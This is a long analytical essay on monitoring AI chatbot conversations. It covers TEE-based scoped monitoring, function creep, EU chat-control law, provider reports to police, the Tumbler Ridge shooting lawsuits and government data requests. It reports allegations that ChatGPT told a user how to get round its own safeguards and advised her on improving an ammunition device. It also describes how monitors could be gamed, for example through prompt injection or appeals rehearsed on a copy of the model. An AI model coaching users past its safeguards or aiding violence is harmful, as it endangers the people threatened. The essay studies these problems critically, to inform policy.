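A sealed monitor can hide conversations from everyone and still search them for the wrong things. Many classifiers compare each conversation with a written description of what to flag. As Rinberg points out in *Auditor-in-a-Box*, the software is the same whether the description is "bioweapon synthesis" or "political affiliation", and the people being monitored cannot see which one is in use. A provider could therefore widen its monitoring by editing a sentence. Attestation could reveal that the description had changed, but not its contents.

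*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (Penchas, Rinberg and G.Z., 2026) proposes fixing the scope in advance. The monitor and the monitored party both sign a list of permitted searches, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs only those searches.

### From a signed plan to an answer

Suppose a software company buys AI services from a provider, and both agree that the provider may look for plans to hurt people. They first write a specification of what data goes in, each step of the computation, and what may come out. Some steps are short programs, and both sides sign the exact text. Others are instructions to a named open-weight model, with written rules for it to follow. This specification lets the provider ask about violence once a week and get a yes or a no, and both sides must sign any change to it.

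The TEE then creates a public key and a private key. The provider encrypts each conversation log with the public key before storing it. Only the private key can decrypt the logs, and it never leaves the TEE in readable form. Rinberg calls this arrangement "ZDR-lite" because the provider keeps the records but cannot read them.

At the end of the week, the provider asks whether anyone in these conversations plans to hurt a named person. Before searching any records, a model in the TEE checks the question against the signed policy and accepts it. If the provider had asked which employees support the state governor, the model should have rejected the question before any search ran. Some questions are harder to classify. "Is anyone hostile to the governor?" could be about violence or politics, so the policy's wording matters a good deal.

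The open-weight model then reads the decrypted logs and answers the question, and an output filter checks the answer before releasing it. The filter can be ordinary code that releases only a single bit, whatever the model has written. But a series of yes/no answers can reveal more than one answer does, as the merger price example showed, so the plan also has to limit the number of questions.

A plan for collecting statistics needs a different filter. In Rinberg's worked example, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's chats concern work and what share are personal. The filter removes personal details and applies a minimum group size of three, which a plan meant to find one dangerous user cannot have.

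### A false flag and an appeal

This week the answer is yes, because an engineer has asked how to kill Harlan overnight without anyone noticing. Harlan is the company's old billing program, but it is also the governor's surname.

The company now has a fixed period to appeal. It needs to know which conversation caused the flag, and the plan can let the TEE show the company that conversation, since the text is its own. Rinberg describes two kinds of appeal. The company can propose a minimal change to the data, such as correcting a misspelling, and have the search run again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag.

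Here the company proposes asking whether Harlan is the name of a computer program. The TEE checks that the signed rules allow the question, finds dozens of conversations about Harlan's invoices, and clears the flag. Nobody at the provider has to read the engineer's request.

The TEE then records a successful appeal in a public log whose past entries nobody can change, along with a brief reason such as "product name mistaken for a person". The log also records failed appeals and rejected questions, but not their text. One successful appeal suggests that a company is honest, but a company that has filed thirty slightly different appeals against the same flag is probably searching for a version that fools the classifier.

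The log is easier to defeat than this suggests. Because the model is open-weight, either side can practise on its own copy, as Rinberg acknowledges. A dishonest customer could try thirty appeals in private and file only the one that worked. A provider could reword an out-of-scope question until the model accepted it.

Rinberg argues that when a flag is mistaken, some evidence exists to show the mistake, and the flagged party has every reason to produce it. He concludes that the classifier can be allowed to flag more. This works for Harlan, but a person who asked about poisons out of curiosity may have no way to prove that was the reason. Appeals also take time. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier already produced about 10,000 false flags, and a more sensitive one would require even more innocent people to explain themselves.

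### Limits of the protocol

Rinberg says plainly that this is no longer zero data retention. The logs are stored, and poor security could expose them. The arrangement therefore doesn't suit a law firm that has promised clients their data won't be stored outside the firm.

The protocol also depends on the TEE, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and on the model. Even a capable model can fail if it lacks information. For example, a question about how a company's computers divide their work may depend on facts that nobody put into the TEE.

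An attacker can also manipulate the model through prompt injection, and one who knows which model will be used can first perfect the planted instructions on a copy. Rinberg suggests that the plan list several models and that the TEE pick one at random. If the planted instructions worked on two models out of five, the attack would fail 60 per cent of the time and might give the attacker away. Each side could also add a secret detector, which the other could not practise against. But a secret detector that reads private records could leak them, so the plan would have to restrict what the detector could send out.

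The prototype runs sample plans in a real TEE, but it is not ready for ordinary use. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and a restart may erase the plans. No one has yet seriously tried to break its security.

#### Searches outside the sealed system

In an ordinary AI service, the provider can read the text when it runs the model and again when it encrypts the log. It could keep a second copy or run another classifier on live traffic, and the signed plan would not reveal this. Although the protocol shows that the TEE answers only the agreed questions, the provider could still ask others elsewhere.

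For audits of AI companies, Rinberg proposes closing this gap with visits by an evaluator from an organisation such as METR. The evaluator would get access to the company's data and part of its code, set up the agreed checks, and return from time to time to verify that they were still connected to the working system. The evaluator could also look for undeclared monitors during these visits. Between visits, the customer would still have to trust the provider, unless the model also ran in a TEE whose code the customer could inspect.

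#### People who did not sign

The signatures protect the parties who sign, who may not be the people whose conversations the monitor reads. An employer and an AI provider could sign a plan to search for signs that staff were forming a union, and the TEE would carry it out. Employees would need a right to see the plan, and perhaps a representative who could refuse to sign it. A private user of a chatbot could in theory sign for herself, but a company with hundreds of millions of users will not negotiate with each one, so she would get a standard plan to accept or decline, much like today's terms of service.

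### The argument from function creep

Some critics think even a well-designed monitor is a mistake. They fear function creep, in which a system built for one purpose is gradually used for others.

They first argue that a government that wants to search conversations on a service with no monitor has to make the company build one, which takes time and lets the company object that it cannot comply. Once a monitor exists, the company can no longer make that objection, and adding a new target takes little work. This premise is especially strong for AI, because software that matches known images needs a collection of images before it can look for anything new, whereas a language model needs only a new description.

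The second premise is that governments can compel the change. Laws requiring companies to help the authorities already exist. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes an Indian rule that requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message if a court or other competent authority orders it. The rule covers only serious offences and does not require services to disclose the contents of messages. China's counter-terrorism law goes further and requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption.

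The critics conclude from these premises that nobody should build the monitor. That conclusion needs two more premises: that no safeguard would hold once a government applied pressure, and that the expected harm from wider monitoring exceeds the harm the monitor would prevent. The last premise is the hardest to judge, because it depends on the country and the misuse. A monitor for biological weapons might be worth some risk of abuse in a country with independent courts, but the same software might do far more harm than good under a government that jails its critics.

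### Scanning on people's own devices

Apple faced this argument in August 2021, when it announced a plan to look for child abuse images on its customers' phones. This is called client-side scanning because the check happens on the user's device, before encryption. The phone would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing until an account had about 30 matches, after which staff would have reviewed them.

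Apple also tried to limit what its system could look for. It would use only image fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and it promised to refuse any government that asked it to look for other images. Critics replied that users could not check the list because a fingerprint does not show what the image is, and that a change in the law might force Apple to break its promise.

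In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a group of cryptographers and security researchers criticized the whole approach. According to anoni.net, they regarded it as a form of mass interception carried out on each user's own phone or computer. Apple postponed its plan within weeks of announcing it and abandoned it in December 2022.

Apple never launched the system, so it is unknown whether the scope would have widened. Experts found that danger credible even with a narrow target, a high threshold and two independent sources for the list. Apple's withdrawal shows that a company can still back out at the planning stage, but this becomes harder once police and child-protection groups depend on the results.

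#### The European dispute

The European Union has been arguing about scanning private messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected the scanning, and the member states did too after years of talks, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

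Providers may scan unencrypted messages if they choose. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as doing so. They rely on a temporary exception to EU privacy law, which lawmakers created in 2021 and extended in 2024. The exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states could not agree on another extension. According to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament had wanted to allow searches for grooming and previously unknown images only after a specific report.

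Parliament had repeatedly rejected scanning without suspicion, but in July its president, Roberta Metsola, used an unusual procedure to get a new version of the exception through. Rudl's *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch* (2026) describes the manoeuvre. The new exception runs until April 2028. Parliament secured an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to the CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

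The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) limits scope by legal wording instead of code. According to its preamble, text-scanning software should only detect patterns that point to abuse, and should not be able to deduce the substance of what people write. Providers should report their error rates and the outcome of users' complaints every year. They should immediately delete data they no longer need, and keep nothing for more than 12 months after detecting suspected abuse. The annual reports serve some of the same purposes as Rinberg's public log, but they depend on the companies' own figures.

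Negotiators hope to settle the permanent rules on 8 December 2026. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine countries want scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to specific users and known material, with a judge's approval.

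Encryption seemed provisionally settled in late November, when anoni.net reported that the three institutions had left encrypted messages out. On 2 December, however, Reuter reported that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning after all. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, also objected that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because providers volunteer for it. The same objection could be made to a plan that an employer signs on behalf of its staff.

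*Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement on the EU law. The charity also believes that matching known images is effective and compatible with privacy.

This history partly supports the argument from function creep. A temporary measure has outlasted two deadlines, and a protection that looked settled came under threat within days. But the exception has always concerned child abuse, and lawmakers rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. The pressure has been to scan for longer and in more places rather than to look for political opinions.

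### If the law orders both sides to sign

Defenders of scoped monitoring have four main replies to the argument from function creep: both sides must agree to any change, the public can see the log, separate institutions can check one another, and unlimited monitoring already exists. The hardest case for all four replies is a law that orders the provider and the customer to sign a wider plan.

If both companies are subject to that law, the two signatures will not stop the order, but they do prevent the provider from making the change alone and in secret. The customer learns of the order and can challenge it in court or take its business elsewhere. A gag order could stop the customer from warning others, but the government would still have to serve a second company and risk a second legal challenge.

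The signatures help more when the companies are in different countries. An American order might not bind a German bank, and the TEE would reject a plan without the bank's signature. But the government could order the provider to search live traffic outside the TEE, so the signatures would seriously hinder the government only if the provider had no other access to the text.

A new plan could also expose old records. Suppose the parties sign a plan in January to look for violence, and in June a court orders them to add political activity. If the same key opens all the logs, the monitor could then search January's conversations for political activity, which users had no reason to expect at the time. Rinberg describes a key tied to the software and the chip, but does not say whether a new plan could reach older logs. Giving each plan its own key and destroying that key when the plan ends would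 prevent this, as would deleting the logs after a short time.

The public log would show that somebody had signed a new plan, which could alert journalists and members of parliament. They would learn much more if the plan itself were public, because the log alone would not show that a new target was "political affiliation". Publishing the permitted topics would reveal little to criminals, who already know that providers look for weapons and fraud. The detailed instructions to the classifier could stay secret, although outsiders would then have to trust someone else to check that the instructions matched the published topics. A government could also forbid publication, and if the log suddenly stopped, that would be a warning but would not prove anything.

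Separation of powers is the only one of the four replies that can stop such an order, not just expose it. The plan could require a third signature from a judge or an independent regulator. The German Bar Association wants a similar safeguard for private messages: a concrete suspicion, a court order, named suspects and protection for lawyers' communications. A judge who finds the law itself unconstitutional can refuse to apply it. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the European Parliament, predicts that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance.

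However, this protection is only as reliable as the institutions that provide it. The temporary exception returned in July despite Parliament's earlier votes, and a third signature would add no protection in a country where the government controls the judges. Apple planned to draw on organisations under different governments to avoid depending on any one country, but a law could have required Apple to drop that rule too.

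A government may not need to give an order. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who says the Council's position would reward services that scan "voluntarily" and penalise those that don't. Similar pressure could lead a provider to propose a wider plan, which customers might accept because they could not do without the model.

The fourth reply is that most AI providers already process readable text, run classifiers on it and store much of it. A government can demand those records from one company, and nothing in the software limits what the company searches for. Replacing such a monitor with a scoped one makes abuse harder and more visible, even if a law can still widen the scope. The critics' first premise therefore does not apply here, because refusing to build the scoped version leaves the existing capability in place.

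The comparison fails for a service that currently cannot read its users' conversations. Adding a scoped monitor there would create a capability that a government could later widen. Lawmakers may also find it easier to require monitoring everywhere once someone has described it as private. Gloria Z may be right that a sealed service can be both private and safe, but a later government could still change what its checks must look for.

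### The case for having no monitor at all

A service without a monitor would keep no records for detecting misuse and report nothing about its users. It would suit a journalist protecting a source, or someone asking about homosexuality in a country that punishes it. Even a small chance of exposure may stop these users from asking. A narrow scope does not fully reassure them, because they have to trust everyone who may control the monitor in the future.

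The developer of such a service can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a sealed classifier can block an answer without reporting the user, as WhatsApp's design allows. A government could still censor subjects by adding them to the blocked list, but it could not learn who had asked about them unless someone also changed the software to release that information.

The drawback is that nobody would piece together misuse spread over several conversations. The intruder who sends four innocent-looking requests over ten days would probably succeed, and a company whose key had been stolen might notice only when the bill arrived. Investigators would have to rely on evidence from outside the service, such as the victims' computers or the suspect's own device.

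The need for a monitor depends on what the model can do. If a model adds little to what a search engine offers, a monitor could prevent little harm, and the case for having none is strong. That case is much weaker for a model that can break into a hospital's network by itself. A provider could therefore offer its weaker models without a monitor and require a scoped monitor for its strongest. The journalist would then have a less capable assistant, and the provider would have to reconsider which models were safe to leave unmonitored as people found new ways to use them.

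## Disclosure: telling the police about an individual user

Even a monitor with a narrow scope will sometimes find a user who seems about to hurt someone. The provider then has to decide whether to give that person's name and words to the police. Retention limits, customer custody and sealed hardware are meant to keep outsiders from learning either, so every such report is an exception to those protections.

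A report by the provider is one of four routes by which a named user's conversations can leave it:

| Route | Who starts it | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The provider | The law permits it in an emergency but does not require it |
| Mandatory report | The provider, on finding apparent child sexual abuse material | The provider must report to NCMEC, the national clearing house |
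| Warrant, subpoena or other order | The police or another government agency | The provider must hand over what a valid order covers |
| Civil litigation | Someone suing the provider, the user or another company | Each side can demand relevant records, under the court's control |

A judge has to approve a search warrant before the police can use it to get a user's conversation. When a provider reports a user voluntarily, no judge is involved, and the provider's staff have usually read the conversation already.

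### What providers may report

The main American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. It bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents, with some exceptions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) describes two relevant ones. A provider may tell the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. It may also disclose messages with the user's consent, which companies usually try to obtain through their privacy policies, though lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Neither exception requires a provider to report anything.

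Companies set their own thresholds for telling the police about a user. OpenAI may contact the police if its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*. Anthropic's wording is broader because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent.

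The emergency exception suits imminent threats better than distant ones. A user who describes a school shooting in detail but gives no date may be very dangerous without creating an immediate emergency. To report him, a provider might have to rely on his consent to a privacy policy that he has probably never read.

South Korean providers have a similar problem. The lawyer 정 (2026) explains in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that no Korean statute requires a private platform to report a user planning an ordinary violent crime. A victim who sued a platform for not reporting would have to base that duty on a contract or general legal principles. But a platform that did report could face a claim under the data protection law, and would have to argue that the exception for urgent threats to life or safety applied.

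### A duty to report child abuse material, but not to look for it

US law requires a provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC. The report may include the material itself and details of the user and the child. OpenAI explains that NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to the police.

This duty applies even under zero data retention (ZDR), so OpenAI still keeps suspected images for review. If its software mistook a clinic's photograph of a child's rash for abuse, the picture could stay with OpenAI until a reviewer cleared it.

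The law doesn't require OpenAI to scan those images. The reason is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons, and under the private search doctrine, courts generally let the police use what such a company finds. But if a law forced the company to search, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and the scan as a search of millions of people without a warrant. Defendants could then ask the court to exclude the evidence, and some guilty people might go free.

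Congress avoided this problem by stating in the law that providers need not monitor their users. Several federal appeals courts have upheld the reporting duty on that basis. One of them held in *United States v. Rosenow* that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto).

The drawback is that a company can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook pages but cannot find it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. The large AI companies have continued to look. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. OpenAI didn't necessarily have eight times as many offenders, because a company may send several reports about one user or image, and the two companies' services differ in size.

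A law requiring providers to report threats of violence they had already found would probably be easier to defend in court than one ordering them to search everyone's conversations.

### Warrants, subpoenas and what the figures show

Police who already suspect someone can demand that person's records. OpenAI's policy (2026) requires American authorities to have a subpoena for account details, such as a name or email address, and a search warrant or its equivalent for conversations. A prosecutor can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone.

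OpenAI's users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland come under its Irish company, which requires an order authorised by a judge before it gives Irish police any user data, even an email address. Police from other countries normally have to send requests to the Irish company through their governments. Both OpenAI companies may disclose data without an order in a life-threatening emergency, so the difference between their rules matters mainly in less urgent investigations.

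It is less clear whether the US Constitution requires a warrant for chatbot conversations. Older Supreme Court decisions about bank records and dialled phone numbers held that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give a company. Later decisions protected emails held by a provider and location records held by a phone company. De Mello Barreto lists the factors in the location case, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018): how revealing the records are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them. Chatbot conversations are often more revealing than location records, but people choose to type them. That weakens the case for protection, at least until AI becomes as hard to avoid at work as a mobile phone.

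Police can also use a warrant to find out who sent a particular prompt. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a child-safety investigation in which an anonymous suspect told an undercover officer what he had typed into ChatGPT. The government then asked OpenAI to identify the user who had sent those prompts. Abdalla considers that request appropriately limited, but warns that governments could misuse the technique. For example, a demand to identify everyone who had asked about a particular protest could expose thousands of people whom nobody suspected of a crime.

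Requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received far fewer requests.

| Government requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
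|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The companies do not hand over data every time. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests, and Anthropic did so for seven of the 20 requests it received for account data. Anthropic reports national security demands only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024, so readers cannot tell whether it received any.

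These tables count government requests but leave out reports that companies make on their own initiative, which may be more numerous. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the 146 requests for content it received in the previous six months.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

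On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that another 27 people were injured. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

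According to 정's summary, the two sides disagree about why OpenAI didn't contact the police. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's safety team recommended a report, but management decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April. In September, people who experienced the attack, including students and school staff, filed 30 more. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. The province wants compensation for its spending after the attack and a court order changing how OpenAI handles violent conversations.

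Besides the failure to warn, the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model in a way that accepted and reinforced violent thoughts instead of discouraging them. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its own safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and advised her on improving it. After the first of these reports, the Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

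No court has held an AI company to a duty to warn the police, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the risk. In a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

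Even if the court recognises such a duty, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have received it eight months before the attack. They might have removed weapons from the house or found help for Van Rootselaar, but they might also have interviewed her, found no crime and closed the file.

The ban was a weak response because it alerted Van Rootselaar that OpenAI had noticed her conversations but did not stop her from opening a second account. Metadata such as a shared device or payment card might have linked the two accounts. If the second account contained more talk of violence, OpenAI would have had stronger grounds for a report than it had in June.

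#### What OpenAI changed

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, it will be more careful with information the user could misuse. It will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and after several such chats OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

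The same announcement reported over 200 police referrals in three months. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objects that OpenAI gave no earlier number for comparison. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers now report people they would previously only have banned. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals led the police to a real danger. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could answer both questions if OpenAI includes the figures.

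### Conversations as evidence in lawsuits

OpenAI and Altman asked the court in California to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused. She found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in seeing court records, especially since the press had already published many of the conversations. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about explosives and other weapons, which the plaintiffs themselves had asked to withhold.

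Corley also rejected the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. The judge thought the public should be able to read it because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

OpenAI had also cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation. But the police had not asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. Corley added that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. The user was dead. Only OpenAI was arguing for confidentiality, and it had its own reasons for keeping the logs out of the newspapers.

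OpenAI's last argument was that the Stored Communications Act protected the logs. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That is narrower than a ruling that the Act doesn't apply, and another company may argue the point better. If later courts hold that chatbots fall outside the Act, users will lose some protection. The Act will no longer require an emergency or the user's consent before a provider reports someone. People who sue will also find it easier to get conversations from a provider, because courts have generally read the Act as barring them from getting the contents of someone's email directly from the email company.

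Litigants can also demand conversations from the user. TechSpot reports that a teenager sued Meta and other companies, saying their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in lawsuits never becomes public.

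Deleting conversations may not keep a provider out of legal trouble either. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI asked a judge to punish the company, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs. A provider that has promised to delete users' conversations can therefore face an opponent in court who wants them as evidence.

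### Two reports that led to arrests

Two Florida cases show what can happen when a provider does contact the police. In Palm Beach County, a ChatGPT user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the local police. They identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. Officers arrested him in May 2026. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

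The other case began on 26 September 2026, when a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported her to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By 30 September she had been charged with making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

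Anthropic had good reason to worry, because the woman named a target and then mentioned a weapon. Reporting her was defensible even if she never meant to act. Whether she committed a crime is a separate question. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) quotes the Florida law as covering a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A threat typed to Claude arguably fits that description because Anthropic's staff may read messages that its software flags, which would mean that the monitoring that detected the threat also helped make it a crime. A threat written in a paper diary would not normally be covered.

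The Palm Beach report led to better evidence. The police could check the conversations against messages that a real victim had received, so their case did not depend on what a man had told a chatbot. In Lee County, the published evidence consists of the conversation and the woman's later explanation of it.

The Lee County conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August, according to the Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

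### Should providers report more people?

The argument for a lower threshold is that a provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. People tell chatbots things they keep from their families, and a threat may appear there months before anyone else notices it. If OpenAI had reported Van Rootselaar, the police would have had a chance to intervene. The Palm Beach case shows that such a report can help the police find a person in danger and stop the man threatening her.

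Neither case shows how often more reports would save a life. People know about Tumbler Ridge because it ended in killings, but they don't hear about users whose equally violent conversations led to nothing. A provider choosing a threshold in advance has to count those users too. Because this form of misuse is rare, most of the people a more sensitive system flagged would be harmless.

Suppose someone thinks preventing one killing is worth 1,000 mistaken police visits, and the police can prevent a fifth of the killings that providers report to them. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if the chance that he will kill someone is above about 1 in 200. If the police can prevent only one killing in 50 because the reports are early and vague, the threshold rises to about 1 in 20. Both thresholds are well below what most people would call "imminent and credible", which supports the case for reporting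 more. But at a threshold of 1 in 200, about 199 of every 200 borderline reports would concern someone who would not have killed anyone.

The calculation depends heavily on what the police do with a report. If hundreds of weak reports arrive every week, officers will have less time for each and may miss the serious ones. A mistaken visit can also end in an arrest. In 2021 a 12-year-old autistic child spent a night in jail after the Lee County Sheriff's Office accused the child of emailing a threat. WINK News' *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child over threat* (2021) reported critically on the arrest. McArthur found that police had used the same Florida law to arrest at least two dozen children in the county in under three years. Those cases did not involve AI, but they show how one sheriff's office treated written threats before AI companies began reporting any to it.

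People in a mental health crisis have particular reason to fear a police visit. Somebody who writes about violent thoughts to understand or resist them may need a doctor, and may become more desperate when armed officers arrive. Before contacting the police, a provider can end the conversation, pause the account or direct the user to a crisis service. These steps would not stop a determined attacker, but they are reasonable responses to the many users who are distressed but not dangerous.

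More reporting could also make people stop confiding in chatbots. After the Lee County arrest, the sheriff warned the public that "you are never truly anonymous." If this deters users with violent thoughts from confiding, the provider will see fewer warning signs and the chatbot will have fewer chances to direct them to help. The most careful users would probably leave first, perhaps for a model on their own computer that nobody monitors, and the provider would then be monitoring mostly impulsive and naive users.

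There is little evidence that people confide less. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The lawsuit shows that some users object to strangers reading their conversations, but not that anyone now writes less freely. Mike Morgan, a lawyer quoted by TechSpot, believes teenagers still tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a therapist because they don't realise who may read their messages. If he is right, people may confide less only once more users learn about arrests and court cases.

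Dropping the requirement of imminence seems easier to justify than accepting weaker evidence. A detailed plan against a named school deserves a report even if the date is months away, but the word "tonight" is not enough reason to report a vague outburst. Providers should decide in advance how they will judge the specificity of a threat, its target and its timing, and who makes the decision. They should also record their reasons in a form that nobody can change afterwards. Such a record would have settled part of the Tumbler Ridge dispute by showing the court who decided against a report and why.

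정 also notes that a company that examines its users' conversations may face more liability than one that never looks, because it cannot say it did not know. If courts punish providers for every missed warning, providers may report almost everyone to protect themselves, or choose systems that leave them unable to read anything.

Some of their business customers already have such systems. Under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI might learn only that an account had triggered a severe alert about violence. It could not tell the police what the user had said or who had been threatened, and it might not know the user's name. The customer would have to read the conversation and make the report.

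## Required sharing: should providers have to give signals to auditors or governments?

A report to the police concerns one person at a time, but a law could also require providers to routinely share what their monitoring finds with an auditor, a regulator or other providers. Several governments already require a little of this, and Congress is considering requiring more. The effects of such a law would depend largely on what providers had to share.

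### What a provider could hand over

| Signal | Example | How confidential it is | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | "On 3 May an AI agent entered a hospital's network" | Embarrassing for the provider, but need not mention any user | Warn victims and fix the weakness |
| Count of flags | 12,400 flags for computer intrusion in March | Low for a large service, higher for a small customer | Notice a large change, without knowing its cause |
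| Flagged content with names removed | 1,000 flagged exchanges | High | Check whether the flags were right, and perhaps recognise the authors |
| Threat indicator | A server's address or a hashed email address | Low for equipment, high for a person | Find or block the same attacker elsewhere |
| Live access | An inspector's login | Highest | Search for anything the login allows |

Removing names from flagged content protects users less than it seems to. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. People often tell a chatbot more about themselves than they type into a search engine.

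Most of the people in such a sample would also be innocent. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier produced 95 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. An auditor who read 1,000 of those flagged conversations at random would find about nine real cases. The auditor could then estimate that about 1 per cent of the flags were right, give or take 0.6 of a percentage point, but would have read about 991 innocent conversations to do so.

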